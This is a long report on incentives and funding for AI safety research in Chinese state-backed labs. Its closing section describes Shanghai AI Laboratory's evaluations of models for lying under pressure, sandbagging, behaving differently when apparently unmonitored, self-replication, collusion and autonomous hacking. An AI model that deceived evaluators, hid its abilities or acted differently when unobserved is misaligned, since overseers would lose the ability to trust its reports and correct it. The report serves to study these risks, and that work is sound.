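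A public manager needs the government's permission for any change, so the two sides consider the harm from cost-cutting when they negotiate. But the government can also replace the manager and keep using some of the manager's ideas. They therefore bargain only over the fraction of the gain that the government can't get without that manager, written as λ (between 0 and 1). They split this equally, so the manager receives λ/2 of the gain.

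Suppose a manager finds a safety improvement worth 10 million yuan. A private contractor would receive 5 million of it. A public manager with a λ of 0.4 would receive 2 million, and so has less reason to look for the improvement. Hart and colleagues conclude that private ownership always costs less, but quality can be higher or lower. Public ownership is clearly better when the harm from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings and either new ideas matter little or the public manager is hard to replace.

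In an AI lab, cost-cutting would include dropping a month of tests to release a model sooner, and quality improvement would include inventing a better test. The model therefore partly supports both arguments. It implies that a state-backed lab would skip fewer established tests but also invent fewer new ones, which is a weakness because the field still lacks reliable tests for deception.

Unlike a prison contractor, which sells to a government that cares about quality, an AI company sells to customers who are mostly not the people at risk, and this difference favours the state. Suppose customers would pay for only a fraction *k* of the value of a safety improvement, and a ministry cares about only a fraction *v*. In this adaptation of the model, the company invests in safety until kβ′(i) = 1, and the state-backed lab invests until (λ/2)vβ′(i) = 1. The state-backed lab therefore invests more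 if λv/2 is larger than *k*.

If customers pay for 5% of the value of the same 10 million yuan improvement, the company receives 0.5 million. The public manager still receives 2 million if the ministry cares about the whole value, and the company receives more only if the ministry cares about less than a quarter of it. People who accept the public-good argument are in effect claiming that *k* is tiny and *v* is large, while those who accept the funder argument think *v* is tiny too.

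Hart and colleagues assume that the government can observe quality even where it can't prove it in court. This assumption suits prisons better than AI, because prison officials can at least try to count injuries. Hart and colleagues cite a Tennessee report in which a private prison recorded 214 injuries over 15 months, against 21 and 51 in two state prisons, though the prisons may have counted differently. A ministry can't make a similar count of an AI system's dangerous abilities if its lab never looked for them.

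### Rewarding what the funder can measure

Teacher pay is the standard example of this problem. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, they may drill the tested material and neglect curiosity and writing, which the test doesn't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the general case, in which workers divide their effort among several tasks.

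They calculate the best reward for a task that the employer can measure when the same worker also has one that the employer can't measure. Call the reward per unit of measured performance α, and number the measured task 1 and the unmeasured task 2:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly effort on each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement.

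In the first bracket, C₁₂ is positive when two tasks compete for the same hours, so the employer should reduce the reward for the measured task to protect the unmeasured one. The more the unmeasured task matters, the larger the reduction should be. The right reward for a task the employer values can even be zero or negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which the job is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. The builder doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work and will divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for speed, the builder gives up money for every hour spent on care and will no longer divide the work as asked, so the best contract is a flat fee.

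A ministry that pays its lab for benchmark scores can weaken safety evaluation even if the lab's managers don't oppose safety. They only have to notice that a researcher who spends a month looking for dangerous behaviour has a month less to raise the score that decides next year's budget. Adding a safety score to the ministry's list may not help either, because the lab could choose safety tests that its model already passes. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

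The same model also undermines the idea that customers protect safety. Revenue is a reward for measured performance, and a commercial lab can't easily remove it. A ministry can avoid such rewards by giving a lab a fixed five-year grant with no ranking targets. If it also asks for a good deal of evaluation, willing researchers will do it. The slack that makes public institutions look inefficient may then leave room for work that nobody can score.

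Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, which is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A lab could judge its capability team by benchmarks and give its evaluation team a fixed budget and separate managers. Companies can do this too, and ByteDance's new alignment department is a step in that direction. The arrangement works only if nobody takes the evaluation team's money or staff when the capability team falls behind.

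### Rivalry between states

A lab that doesn't compete for customers may still be racing other labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI without mentioning customers. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

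A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

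s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Knowledge makes things worse in the two-team case. If each team knows its own skill, or if both know everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds.

State backing can change both the enmity between labs (*e*) and the number of labs (*n*). Suppose that four commercial labs have an enmity of 0.5, because a company that comes second can still sell a good product. With μ at 1, their safety level is 0.5. If four governments take over the labs and regard a foreign victory as a national defeat, *e* rises to 1 and the safety level falls to 0.25, even though the labs no longer have customers. If governments instead merge the four labs into two national projects, the level returns to 0.5. In this model, rivalry between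 states can lower safety without any competition for customers, and can lower it further than commercial rivalry does.

More recent work assumes that governments want their rivals to be weaker. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a coefficient of rivalry. A country that pauses to improve safety becomes less secure by this measure if its rival keeps going. If alignment slows progress, both countries reduce it to the lowest level they can tolerate. The paper leaves the harm from a catastrophe out of the formula, on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate threat and misalignment a later one, and the result depends heavily on this omission.

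*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. The choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled system, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system. If a government thinks the harm is large enough, pausing is in its own interest. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) concerns firms, but its argument also applies to states. Rivals can sometimes keep to a slower pace because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. This is harder when a firm can hide its best models for a long time and build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, and state secrecy would create the same problem.

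In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Ministries may not behave like players in an experiment, but officials who learn that a foreign lab has skipped its safety tests may be similarly tempted to skip their own.

Governments talk like rivals. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked American labs in September 2026 to slow down together, the Trump administration refused, partly because China wasn't slowing down. China also rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A government with that view might fund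 a lot of safety research but refuse to let it delay AI development.

How well a race model describes a particular lab depends on whether its funders want it to come first. Shanghai AI Laboratory is in China, whose leaders see themselves as competing with the United States in AI. The Swiss universities behind Apertus aren't trying to beat OpenAI, so a race model hardly applies to them.

### An invented example

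In this hypothetical example, two labs each have 100 staff with the same skills and interests. One answers to customers and the other to a ministry, and each divides its staff between capability work and evaluation.

The reward from each activity grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, so each additional person adds less than the one before. If capability has weight *A* and evaluation has weight *E*, the lab tries to maximize A√(capability staff) + E√(evaluation staff). The total is largest when moving one more person between the activities would make no difference, which happens when the ratio of capability staff to evaluation staff is (A/E)².

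The researchers' own interest gives each activity a weight of 1, and the funder adds to that. Customers add 2 for capability, and 0.5 for evaluation because they care a little about whether the product is safe. The ministry can choose how much to add to each.

| What the funder rewards | Weights (capability, evaluation) | Capability staff | Evaluation staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay mostly for capability | 3 and 1.5 | 80 | 20 |
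| Ministry gives a fixed grant and no targets | 1 and 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Ministry adds 2 for capability | 3 and 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Ministry adds 2 for capability and 1 for evaluation | 3 and 2 | 69 | 31 |
| Ministry fears a foreign rival, adds 4 for capability and 1 for evaluation | 5 and 2 | 86 | 14 |

The ministry's lab has half as many evaluators as the commercial lab when the ministry rewards only capability, and two and a half times as many when it gives a fixed grant, although the lab's ownership is the same in both cases. In the last row, the ministry still rewards evaluation exactly as before, but more than half of the evaluators have moved to other work only because the ministry has become more eager for capability.

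The generous result for the fixed grant depends on researchers finding both activities equally interesting. If their own interest in evaluation has a weight of only 0.25, the lab with a fixed grant and the commercial lab each have about 6 evaluators, so freedom from the market does not add evaluators. A fixed grant gives the people inside a lab more influence over what it does, for better or worse, and this may be the best way to understand why two labs with similar public funding do very different amounts of safety research.

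Staff numbers also don't measure what the evaluators do. If the ministry counts finished reports, a lab with 31 evaluators can assign most of them to short routine tests and leave a few to look for serious problems, and the commercial lab's 20 evaluators might find more of them.

### What each argument predicts

The two arguments lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can sometimes observe.

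| What to look at | If the public-good argument is right | If the funder argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of its own models | The lab tests its newest models for dangerous capabilities before release, even where no rule requires it | The lab runs the tests its funder asks for, and studies other developers' models more readily than its own |
| Staffing | Safety teams are larger, relative to the lab, than at similar companies, and keep their people when a rival pulls ahead | Safety teams are smaller, and shrink when the funder sets a new capability target |
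| Publication | The lab shares its methods and publishes bad results about its own named models | The lab publishes general methods and good scores, with few bad results about its own models |
| Response to rules | A new rule changes little, because the lab was already doing the work | The lab quickly does more of whatever the rule counts, and little else |

Publication is the easiest of these to check, but also the easiest to misread. A lab may test its models carefully and keep the results secret because they would help attackers or because a ministry told it to. A lack of published results is therefore only weak evidence against the public-good argument. A detailed report of a dangerous failure in the lab's own latest model would be strong evidence for it, since a lab that cared only about pleasing its funder would have little reason to publish one.

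A state-backed lab's testing and staffing are best compared with those of private labs in the same country, which face the same regulators and hire from the same universities. Comparing Shanghai AI Laboratory with Anthropic would mix the effect of state backing with other differences between China and the United States.

Hart and colleagues' model also implies that state-backed labs should be relatively good at running established tests and relatively poor at inventing new ones. If a state-backed lab invents unusually many safety tests, either its researchers get more credit for their ideas than the model assumes, or they are working for something other than reward.

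Changes at a single lab would be the most informative evidence. If a ministry starts to judge a lab on its evaluation work and staff move into it within a year or two, the funder was probably deciding how much safety work the lab did. If the ministry changes nothing but the safety work collapses when the director leaves, the director probably was. Zhou took over Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2024, so comparing the lab's safety work before and after that date would be a natural place to start.

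## Money and people for safety research in China's state-backed labs

Figures for what Chinese state-backed labs spend on safety research each year are hard to find, and most claims about how much they invest in it are based on counts of papers instead. Comparing Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety work before and after Zhou Bowen's arrival would require the lab's annual spending figures.

A lab's investment in safety research is the money, staff time and computing power it devotes to the work. The papers, tests and software it produces are a poor guide to that investment, since some papers take far more work than others.

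Computing power should be counted separately from money, because money can't always buy it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese AI industry that is building around a shortage of computing power. In a lab that is short of chips, a safety team with a good salary budget may still have to wait for chips that another team is using to train the next model. A shortage matters little for sending test questions to a finished model, but a lot for research that involves training models.

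### What is known about each lab

Shanghai AI Laboratory has a Safety and Trustworthy AI programme and released the Shu'an safety platform in 2026. It also builds the InternLM models, so safety research and model development share the lab's resources. There is no reliable public information on how the lab divides those resources. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a long and admiring state-media feature about the lab's safety work, gives no figures for budget, staff or computing power.

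The feature gives a clue about staffing when it describes students from Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji universities using the lab's workstations to try to make leading models produce mistakes. If students do much of the testing, more people work on it than the lab's payroll shows, and the universities are paying for part of the work. By mid-2025 the lab had put nearly 100 models through its test platform, trained more than 200 Shanghai companies in AI safety and set up a centre for evaluating medical models with over 30 hospitals. All of this takes staff time, but much of it helps businesses and hospitals use AI products and has little to do with frontier risk.

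The feature's title refers to Zhou's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and performance should improve at roughly the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. The law sets a target for results rather than spending, so a lab could meet it with a small safety budget if safety turned out to be easy, or fall short despite a huge one.

Even less is known about the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to ChinaTalk, safety is one function within the academy's much broader mission and competes with everything else for resources. ChinaTalk gives the academy's Emu3.5 model as an example of its capability work. The academy has put some effort into bringing people together, which costs much less than a year of experiments. Its 2023 conference was the first to give a full day to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most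 kinds of thinking, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024).

The Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance opened in September 2024 with safety as its stated purpose, so its whole budget would count as safety investment. But reliable figures for its budget, staff and computing power are hard to find. Its output includes a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. A few engineers could have written that tool, so it is little evidence of the institute's size.

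Adding up the staff of China's AI safety institutions can mean counting the same people twice. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff or budget. The people who do its work already have jobs at places such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing academy.

ByteDance has been a little more open than the state-backed labs about its resources for safety research. It promised its new alignment department computing capacity as well as staff, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. It did not say how much computing power it would provide, but outsiders can at least ask later whether it kept the promise.

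### Why there is almost no other payer

China has no equivalent of Coefficient Giving, one of the American charitable funders of AI safety research. It does have 539 billionaires with a combined wealth of $2.2 trillion, according to Forbes figures that ChinaTalk cites. One or two of them could fund a sizeable research field, but they haven't, partly for legal reasons.

Chinese charity grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and so did corruption scandals and official unease about groups outside state control. The 2016 Charity Law gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, and in return required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The government still wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but it didn't want donors setting their own agenda. Article 4 of the law now places charitable work under Communist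 Party leadership. ChinaTalk treats that wording as part of the 2016 reform, while EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) dates it to a 2023 amendment.

The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, matters more to AI safety because so many of the field's donors are American. A foreign non-profit that wants to fund work in China must either register an office there, under a system that the public security authorities oversee, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary activity must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate books for it.

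Many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home in the years after the law, according to Shawn Shieh, a researcher on Chinese non-profits cited in a ChinaTalk essay by Nick Corvino. Chinese safety groups therefore can't expect much help from the boom in American giving, which Corvino predicts will take Western donations for AI safety well beyond $1 billion a year by 2027.

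Domestic giving is much smaller than American giving, and it comes from different people.

| Charitable giving in 2023 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
| From companies | 77% | 7% |
| From individuals | 22% | 67% |

Foundations supplied another 19% of American giving. The Chinese total is an estimate by Tsinghua University and the data firm Yishan. It covers donations to social organisations and Red Cross bodies, so the two columns may not cover quite the same things, but no plausible difference in method would close a roughly 27-fold gap.

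The large corporate share probably makes unusual projects harder to fund. Corporate donors want to protect their brands and stay on good terms with regulators, and a new school is a safer gift than research on whether AI might escape control. In 2023, health received 37% of Chinese donations, education 25%, and scientific research of every kind a little under 10%, or 14.6 billion yuan. If 1% of the research money had gone to AI safety, the total would have been about $20 million, less than a tenth of even Corvino's low estimate of what Western donors spend on AI safety in a year. The true figure is unknown because the survey doesn't track AI safety separately.

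Companies in China pay for safety work on their own products, and some buy it from firms such as RealAI. But the state is almost the only funder of research that no customer wants. If a state-backed lab's ministry isn't interested in a project, the lab can't easily get money from a foundation instead, so officials' priorities matter more than they would in a country with many donors.

### What the state has paid for

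China had made no major state investment in safety research by January 2024, according to an assessment by Concordia AI that Sixth Tone reported. The assessment covered grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research, as well as government plans and pilot projects. A grant programme for generative AI safety and evaluation was announced in December 2023, but Sixth Tone thought it was too early to tell whether this marked a change and did not report the programme's budget.

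Local governments had shown some interest by then. Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu and Guangdong province had published measures to promote AGI or large models, and some of these called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions. Beijing also asked for safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. But a call for research does not itself provide funding, and Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) notes that the policies in the three biggest AI hubs aimed mainly to speed up development.

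Two and a half years later, there was still little public evidence on funding. EconoTimes wrote in October 2026 that a lack of targeted funding figures made independent researchers' prospects difficult to assess. The state was clearly paying for some safety work by then. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had started building a national safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, aimed at problems such as data leaks and made-up answers. Paying customers also complain about these problems, so the project is weak evidence that the state funds what the market neglects.

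Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding for it. Counting him as one full-time safety researcher would therefore overstate his time on safety more than threefold. He said that many of his colleagues did safety work voluntarily, out of personal motivation.

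### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI has published the most useful counts of Chinese safety papers. For its 2024 report, it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It counted only those about frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research, and left out many relevant papers on smaller models. Alignment was the most common topic, and few papers tried to explain how frontier models work internally.

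A research group counted as "key" if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three names on three or more papers, since senior researchers who guide a project are usually listed last.

| | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per month | Nearly 15, averaged over six months | About 36 in June 2025, 57 in April 2026 |
| Key research groups | 11, mostly at universities | 28, of which 20 at universities |
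| Shanghai AI Laboratory | One of the 11 groups | Co-author of about one paper in ten |

The 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' account of the report, which Concordia AI published in July. Output appears to have nearly quadrupled in two years, but the later numbers are for single months, and a conference deadline can make one month unusually busy. The total number of papers about large models has also multiplied, so safety's share of Chinese AI research may have grown much less, or not at all.

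The number of key groups needs to be interpreted with similar care. If Concordia AI kept the three-paper threshold, more groups would pass it whenever output rose, even if no new group started work on safety. The number also depends heavily on the test for inclusion. The list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in spring 2024 because Concordia AI had made the test much harder, even though monthly output was rising.

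A tenth of the papers is a large share for one institution, and it supports the view that Shanghai AI Laboratory takes safety more seriously than other Chinese state-backed labs do. But the share isn't enough to work out how many people there work on safety. If it held in April 2026, the lab co-authored about six papers that month. If each paper took five people four months (20 person-months) and the lab's own staff did all the work, keeping up that pace would take 120 people. If each took two people two months and university partners did two thirds of the work, it would take eight. Both sets of assumptions are believable, yet the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 15.

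State-backed labs account for only a minority of China's key safety research groups. Of the 28 groups, 20 are at universities, which leaves at most eight at state-backed labs and companies combined. Most Chinese universities are public, so the state also pays for much of their safety research, but through salaries and student stipends that it would pay whatever the professors chose to study.

### Calls for a fixed share

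Several prominent Chinese scientists and executives have asked for a guaranteed share of resources for safety. Sixth Tone collected three such proposals, all from November 2023. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just started an AI company, wanted at least a fifth of researchers to work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, asked for 10% of capital to go to safety. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed an international statement calling for a third of AI research and development funding to be spent on it.

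The proposals would have different effects even at the same percentage. A fifth of the researchers might get far less than a fifth of the computing power, which is often the scarcer resource. A lab could spend a share of capital on buildings. A lab that counted everything *anquan* covers could meet even the strictest of these targets mostly with content filters and network defences.

No Chinese ministry or state-backed lab seems to have adopted any of these shares. In May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* still listed minimum funding levels as something experts were discussing. The idea had prominent supporters, so a lack of status does not explain its failure. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and that he and Yao are both leading figures in the China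 AI Safety and Development Association. Their association advises the government, but they had not gained a research budget.

A fixed share for safety research would at least be easy to check, which may be one reason labs avoid setting one. Huang Tiejun called for equal investment in risks and development, but outsiders can't tell how far his own academy fell short because they don't know how much it invests in either.

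### A shortage of money or a low priority

Corvino argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of funding and jobs, not ideology. He met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on it full time, but the only openings were poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of posts. The number of papers is consistent with his account. It has grown quickly without any known surge in dedicated funding, which would be odd if Chinese researchers thought the subject was foreign paranoia.

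The other view is that money is short because China's leaders give these risks low priority. The best evidence comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a large think tank under the industry ministry that also tests models. In November 2025 it proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them. According to AI Safety in China, the academy rated loss of control of an AGI "medium-low" because it thought this very severe but unlikely in the near term. It rated data leaks from chatbots higher, at medium, though they are less harmful.

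A ranking built this way will nearly always put research on future systems near the bottom, because their technology is immature by definition. The academy said that the risks from such systems deserve long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But the tests it published alongside the ranking examined 15 coding models for security risks that already exist.

China's state security minister put the security of the regime first when he listed six AI risks in September 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on Newsweek. At the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, experts presented a report warning of dangers to human survival, but the official summaries of the main sessions didn't address AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving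 the discussion there.

China's leaders are, however, paying attention to AI safety. *AI Safety in China* reported that in 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, with safety on the agenda. Government plans for public safety and emergencies began to mention AI safety the same year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Xi's remarks about human control followed in 2026. None of these events came with a published research budget.

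Corvino's explanation works well for independent groups, because the charity and NGO laws, which weren't written with AI in mind, would keep them poor even if every official in Beijing feared loss of control. It works less well for state-backed labs, because the state has plenty of money. The national AI fund alone has reportedly put about 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek for a tiny stake. That sum couldn't simply have been moved to safety research, since the fund's investments are meant to earn a return and research grants aren't. But a government that can invest that much in one company could fund a large safety programme if it wanted to. A shortage of money for safety in these labs is mostly a result of what officials have chosen to fund.

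If officials did change their minds, the shortage of people would outlast the shortage of money. Fu told Sixth Tone that researchers need to know that safety work won't hold their careers back, and a three-year grant can't guarantee that. The first money would probably go to professors who already run groups, most of them at universities, and state-backed labs would then have to compete with ByteDance for those professors' students.

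## What the Chinese state-backed labs test for and what they found

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests leading AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into servers, and for behaviors that could make a model hard to control, such as lying under pressure. It published a first set of results in July 2025 and an update, version 1.5, in February 2026. Together they list 31 models, none of them the lab's own. The results show that a state-backed lab can do serious research on risks that few customers ask about, but they reveal much less about how the lab handles the risks of its own InternLM models.

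### The 45-degree principle

Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law", the goal of improving safety as fast as capability, guides both sets of tests. A developer that makes a model more capable but no safer falls below the 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis.

To place a model on such a graph, researchers need a number for capability and a number for safety. For Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the July report, the team rescaled the results of each ability test so that the weakest model scored 0 and the strongest scored 1:

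rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

A model's capability score is then half its average on general tests, such as mathematics and coding, and half its average on specialised tests for the risk in question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, the lowest score was 25.2% and the highest was 77.8%. GPT-4o scored 50%, so its rescaled score is 24.8 ÷ 52.6, or about 0.47. If the team added a new model that scored 95%, GPT-4o's rescaled score would drop to about 0.36, even though GPT-4o hadn't changed. These scores can rank the models in one report, but they can't show whether safety has kept up with capability from one year to the next, as the 45-degree principle requires.

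A model too weak to hack anything gets a perfect safety score for hacking, because the score is 1 minus the share of challenges that the model solves. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, solved none and scored 1, while DeepSeek-R1 solved a quarter and scored 0.75. On the lab's graph, safety therefore falls as capability rises, and the team concluded that the two involve an inherent trade-off. But much of this trade-off comes from how the team defined safety. Ren and colleagues found that safety scores also fell as capability rose in tests of knowledge useful for biological weapons. Neither result shows that making a model more capable weakens its safeguards.

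### How a model gets its zone

The lab wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI and published version 1.0 in July 2025. The project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four kinds of risk: misuse by malicious people, loss of control, accidents in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks, which arise when institutions can't cope with widespread AI. The tests cover seven areas, but not accidents.

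For each area, researchers describe the setting in which a model would operate, who or what would cause the harm, and the abilities the model would need. In one hacking test, the setting was an isolated computer with hacking tools and internet access. The threat was a moderately skilled criminal using a model to attack known weaknesses more efficiently, and the necessary abilities included coding, planning and knowledge of computer security.

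Researchers use this description to set two limits. The red line is an outcome nobody should accept. The yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome, and it serves as an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

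| Risk area | What the 2025 tests examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Solving security challenges, carrying out an attack without help | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory procedures, knowledge of hazards, refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other models | Most models yellow |
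| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, hiding abilities | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Behaving differently when apparently unmonitored | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Collusion has no zone because the lab's method relates risk to a single model's capability, and collusion depends on how many agents interact.

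Turning test scores into a zone takes judgement, so two careful teams could choose different zones from the same scores. For biology and chemistry, the lab had test scores but said it would need a detailed study of how an attack might happen before it could make firmer claims.

### The July 2025 tests

The lab tested 18 models from seven developers. It ran some of its ability tests and its main hacking test with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

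The hacking test consisted of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model could run commands, see the results and choose its next step, using up to 30 messages and three answers. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 25% of the challenges, while OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models solved 22.5%. In the original competitions, the fastest human team had needed less than 11 minutes for all but two of the challenges that the models solved. The other two had taken 42 and 132 minutes.

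Of 90 successful attempts, 83 succeeded on the first answer, and a model that got its first answer wrong rarely recovered. Results also depended heavily on how the team ran a model. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B solved 5% of the challenges without step-by-step reasoning and 17.5% with it. Each model had only one short run at each challenge, and a determined attacker could probably get better results from it, so the green zone for hacking is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

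To test honesty, the researchers first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it treated as true. They then gave it a reason to say something else and checked whether it contradicted its earlier answer. About 83% of the models contradicted their earlier answers under pressure, according to the summary in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Yet the lab had put most models in the green zone for deception. A green rating evidently means only that the lab saw too little to raise an early warning, not that the model is honest.

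Another test was for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. The team measured each model's score on a general knowledge test and then told the model to aim for a particular lower score. The models that were best at following instructions were also the best at hitting the lower score. This ability is worrying because evaluators need to know what a model can really do, but the test doesn't show whether a model would hide its abilities without being told to.

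Researchers tested for uncontrolled AI research by checking whether models behave well only when they think someone is watching. They told a model that it was either in a monitored evaluation or in unmonitored use, then sent it jailbreak prompts. If the prompts worked more often in the unmonitored case, the model might have been faking good behaviour. Most models showed no worrying gap, but some advanced reasoning models showed a moderate one.

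In the persuasion test, people discussed nine controversial topics with models that tried to change their minds. More capable models were generally more persuasive. Weaker ones sometimes left people more committed to their original view.

### What changed in version 1.5

| | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models listed | 18, from 7 developers | 13, from 10 developers |
| Chinese models among them | 8 | 8 |
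| Areas with new tests | 7 | 5, without biology and chemistry or collusion |
| Main new hacking test | 40 separate challenges | 32 simulated environments |
| Zones in the summary table | For 6 areas | None |

Without the zones, the two reports are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues describe current risks as manageable overall, but the summary table doesn't show whether newer models have moved from green to yellow. The update does add experiments on how to reduce the risks.

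#### Hacking and defence

Capture-the-flag challenges can flatter an AI hacker, because the player knows that every target has a weakness. PACEbench, the hacking test in version 1.5, includes machines with no known weakness, so a model has to work out which ones are worth attacking. Its environments are of four types:

| Environment | Number | Weight in the final score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
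| One vulnerable machine | 17 | 20% | 59% |
| Several machines, usually including safe ones | 7 | 30% | 37% |
| A chain of machines, each reached through the last | 5 | 30% | 13% |
| A machine behind a firewall | 3 | 20% | 33% |

The test covered ten models, with five attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total, 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. xAI's Grok 4 scored only 0.012. Models that could break into a single machine often got sidetracked when it was surrounded by safe ones. No model completed the hardest chain, in which it had to break into one network and use what it found there to attack another.

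The report is inconsistent about firewalls. The text says that no model got past one, but the results table shows one success in three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The table is probably right, because the total scores only add up if those successes count. The discrepancy matters because even one successful break-in past a modern firewall would mean that AI hacking had already passed its supposed limit. The section's conclusion also mentions seven models, although the table has ten, so the researchers may have reused text from an earlier study.

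In the defence experiment, one AI agent attacked a website and another repaired it. The attacker recorded which file had the weakness and how it had got in, and the defender used this to write a fix. After five rounds, the defender had stopped 90% of the attacks while keeping the site working. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, up to 60% of the fixes worked by breaking part of the site.

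#### Persuasion and honesty

In the new persuasion tests, models tried to persuade other models. In one test, they tried to reverse another model's opinion, and the ten persuaders succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In another, they tried to influence a vote, and ByteDance's Doubao succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-5.2 65%. People may be harder to persuade than the model used in their place, so these results are better evidence of how easily AI agents could mislead each other than of how easily they could influence elections.

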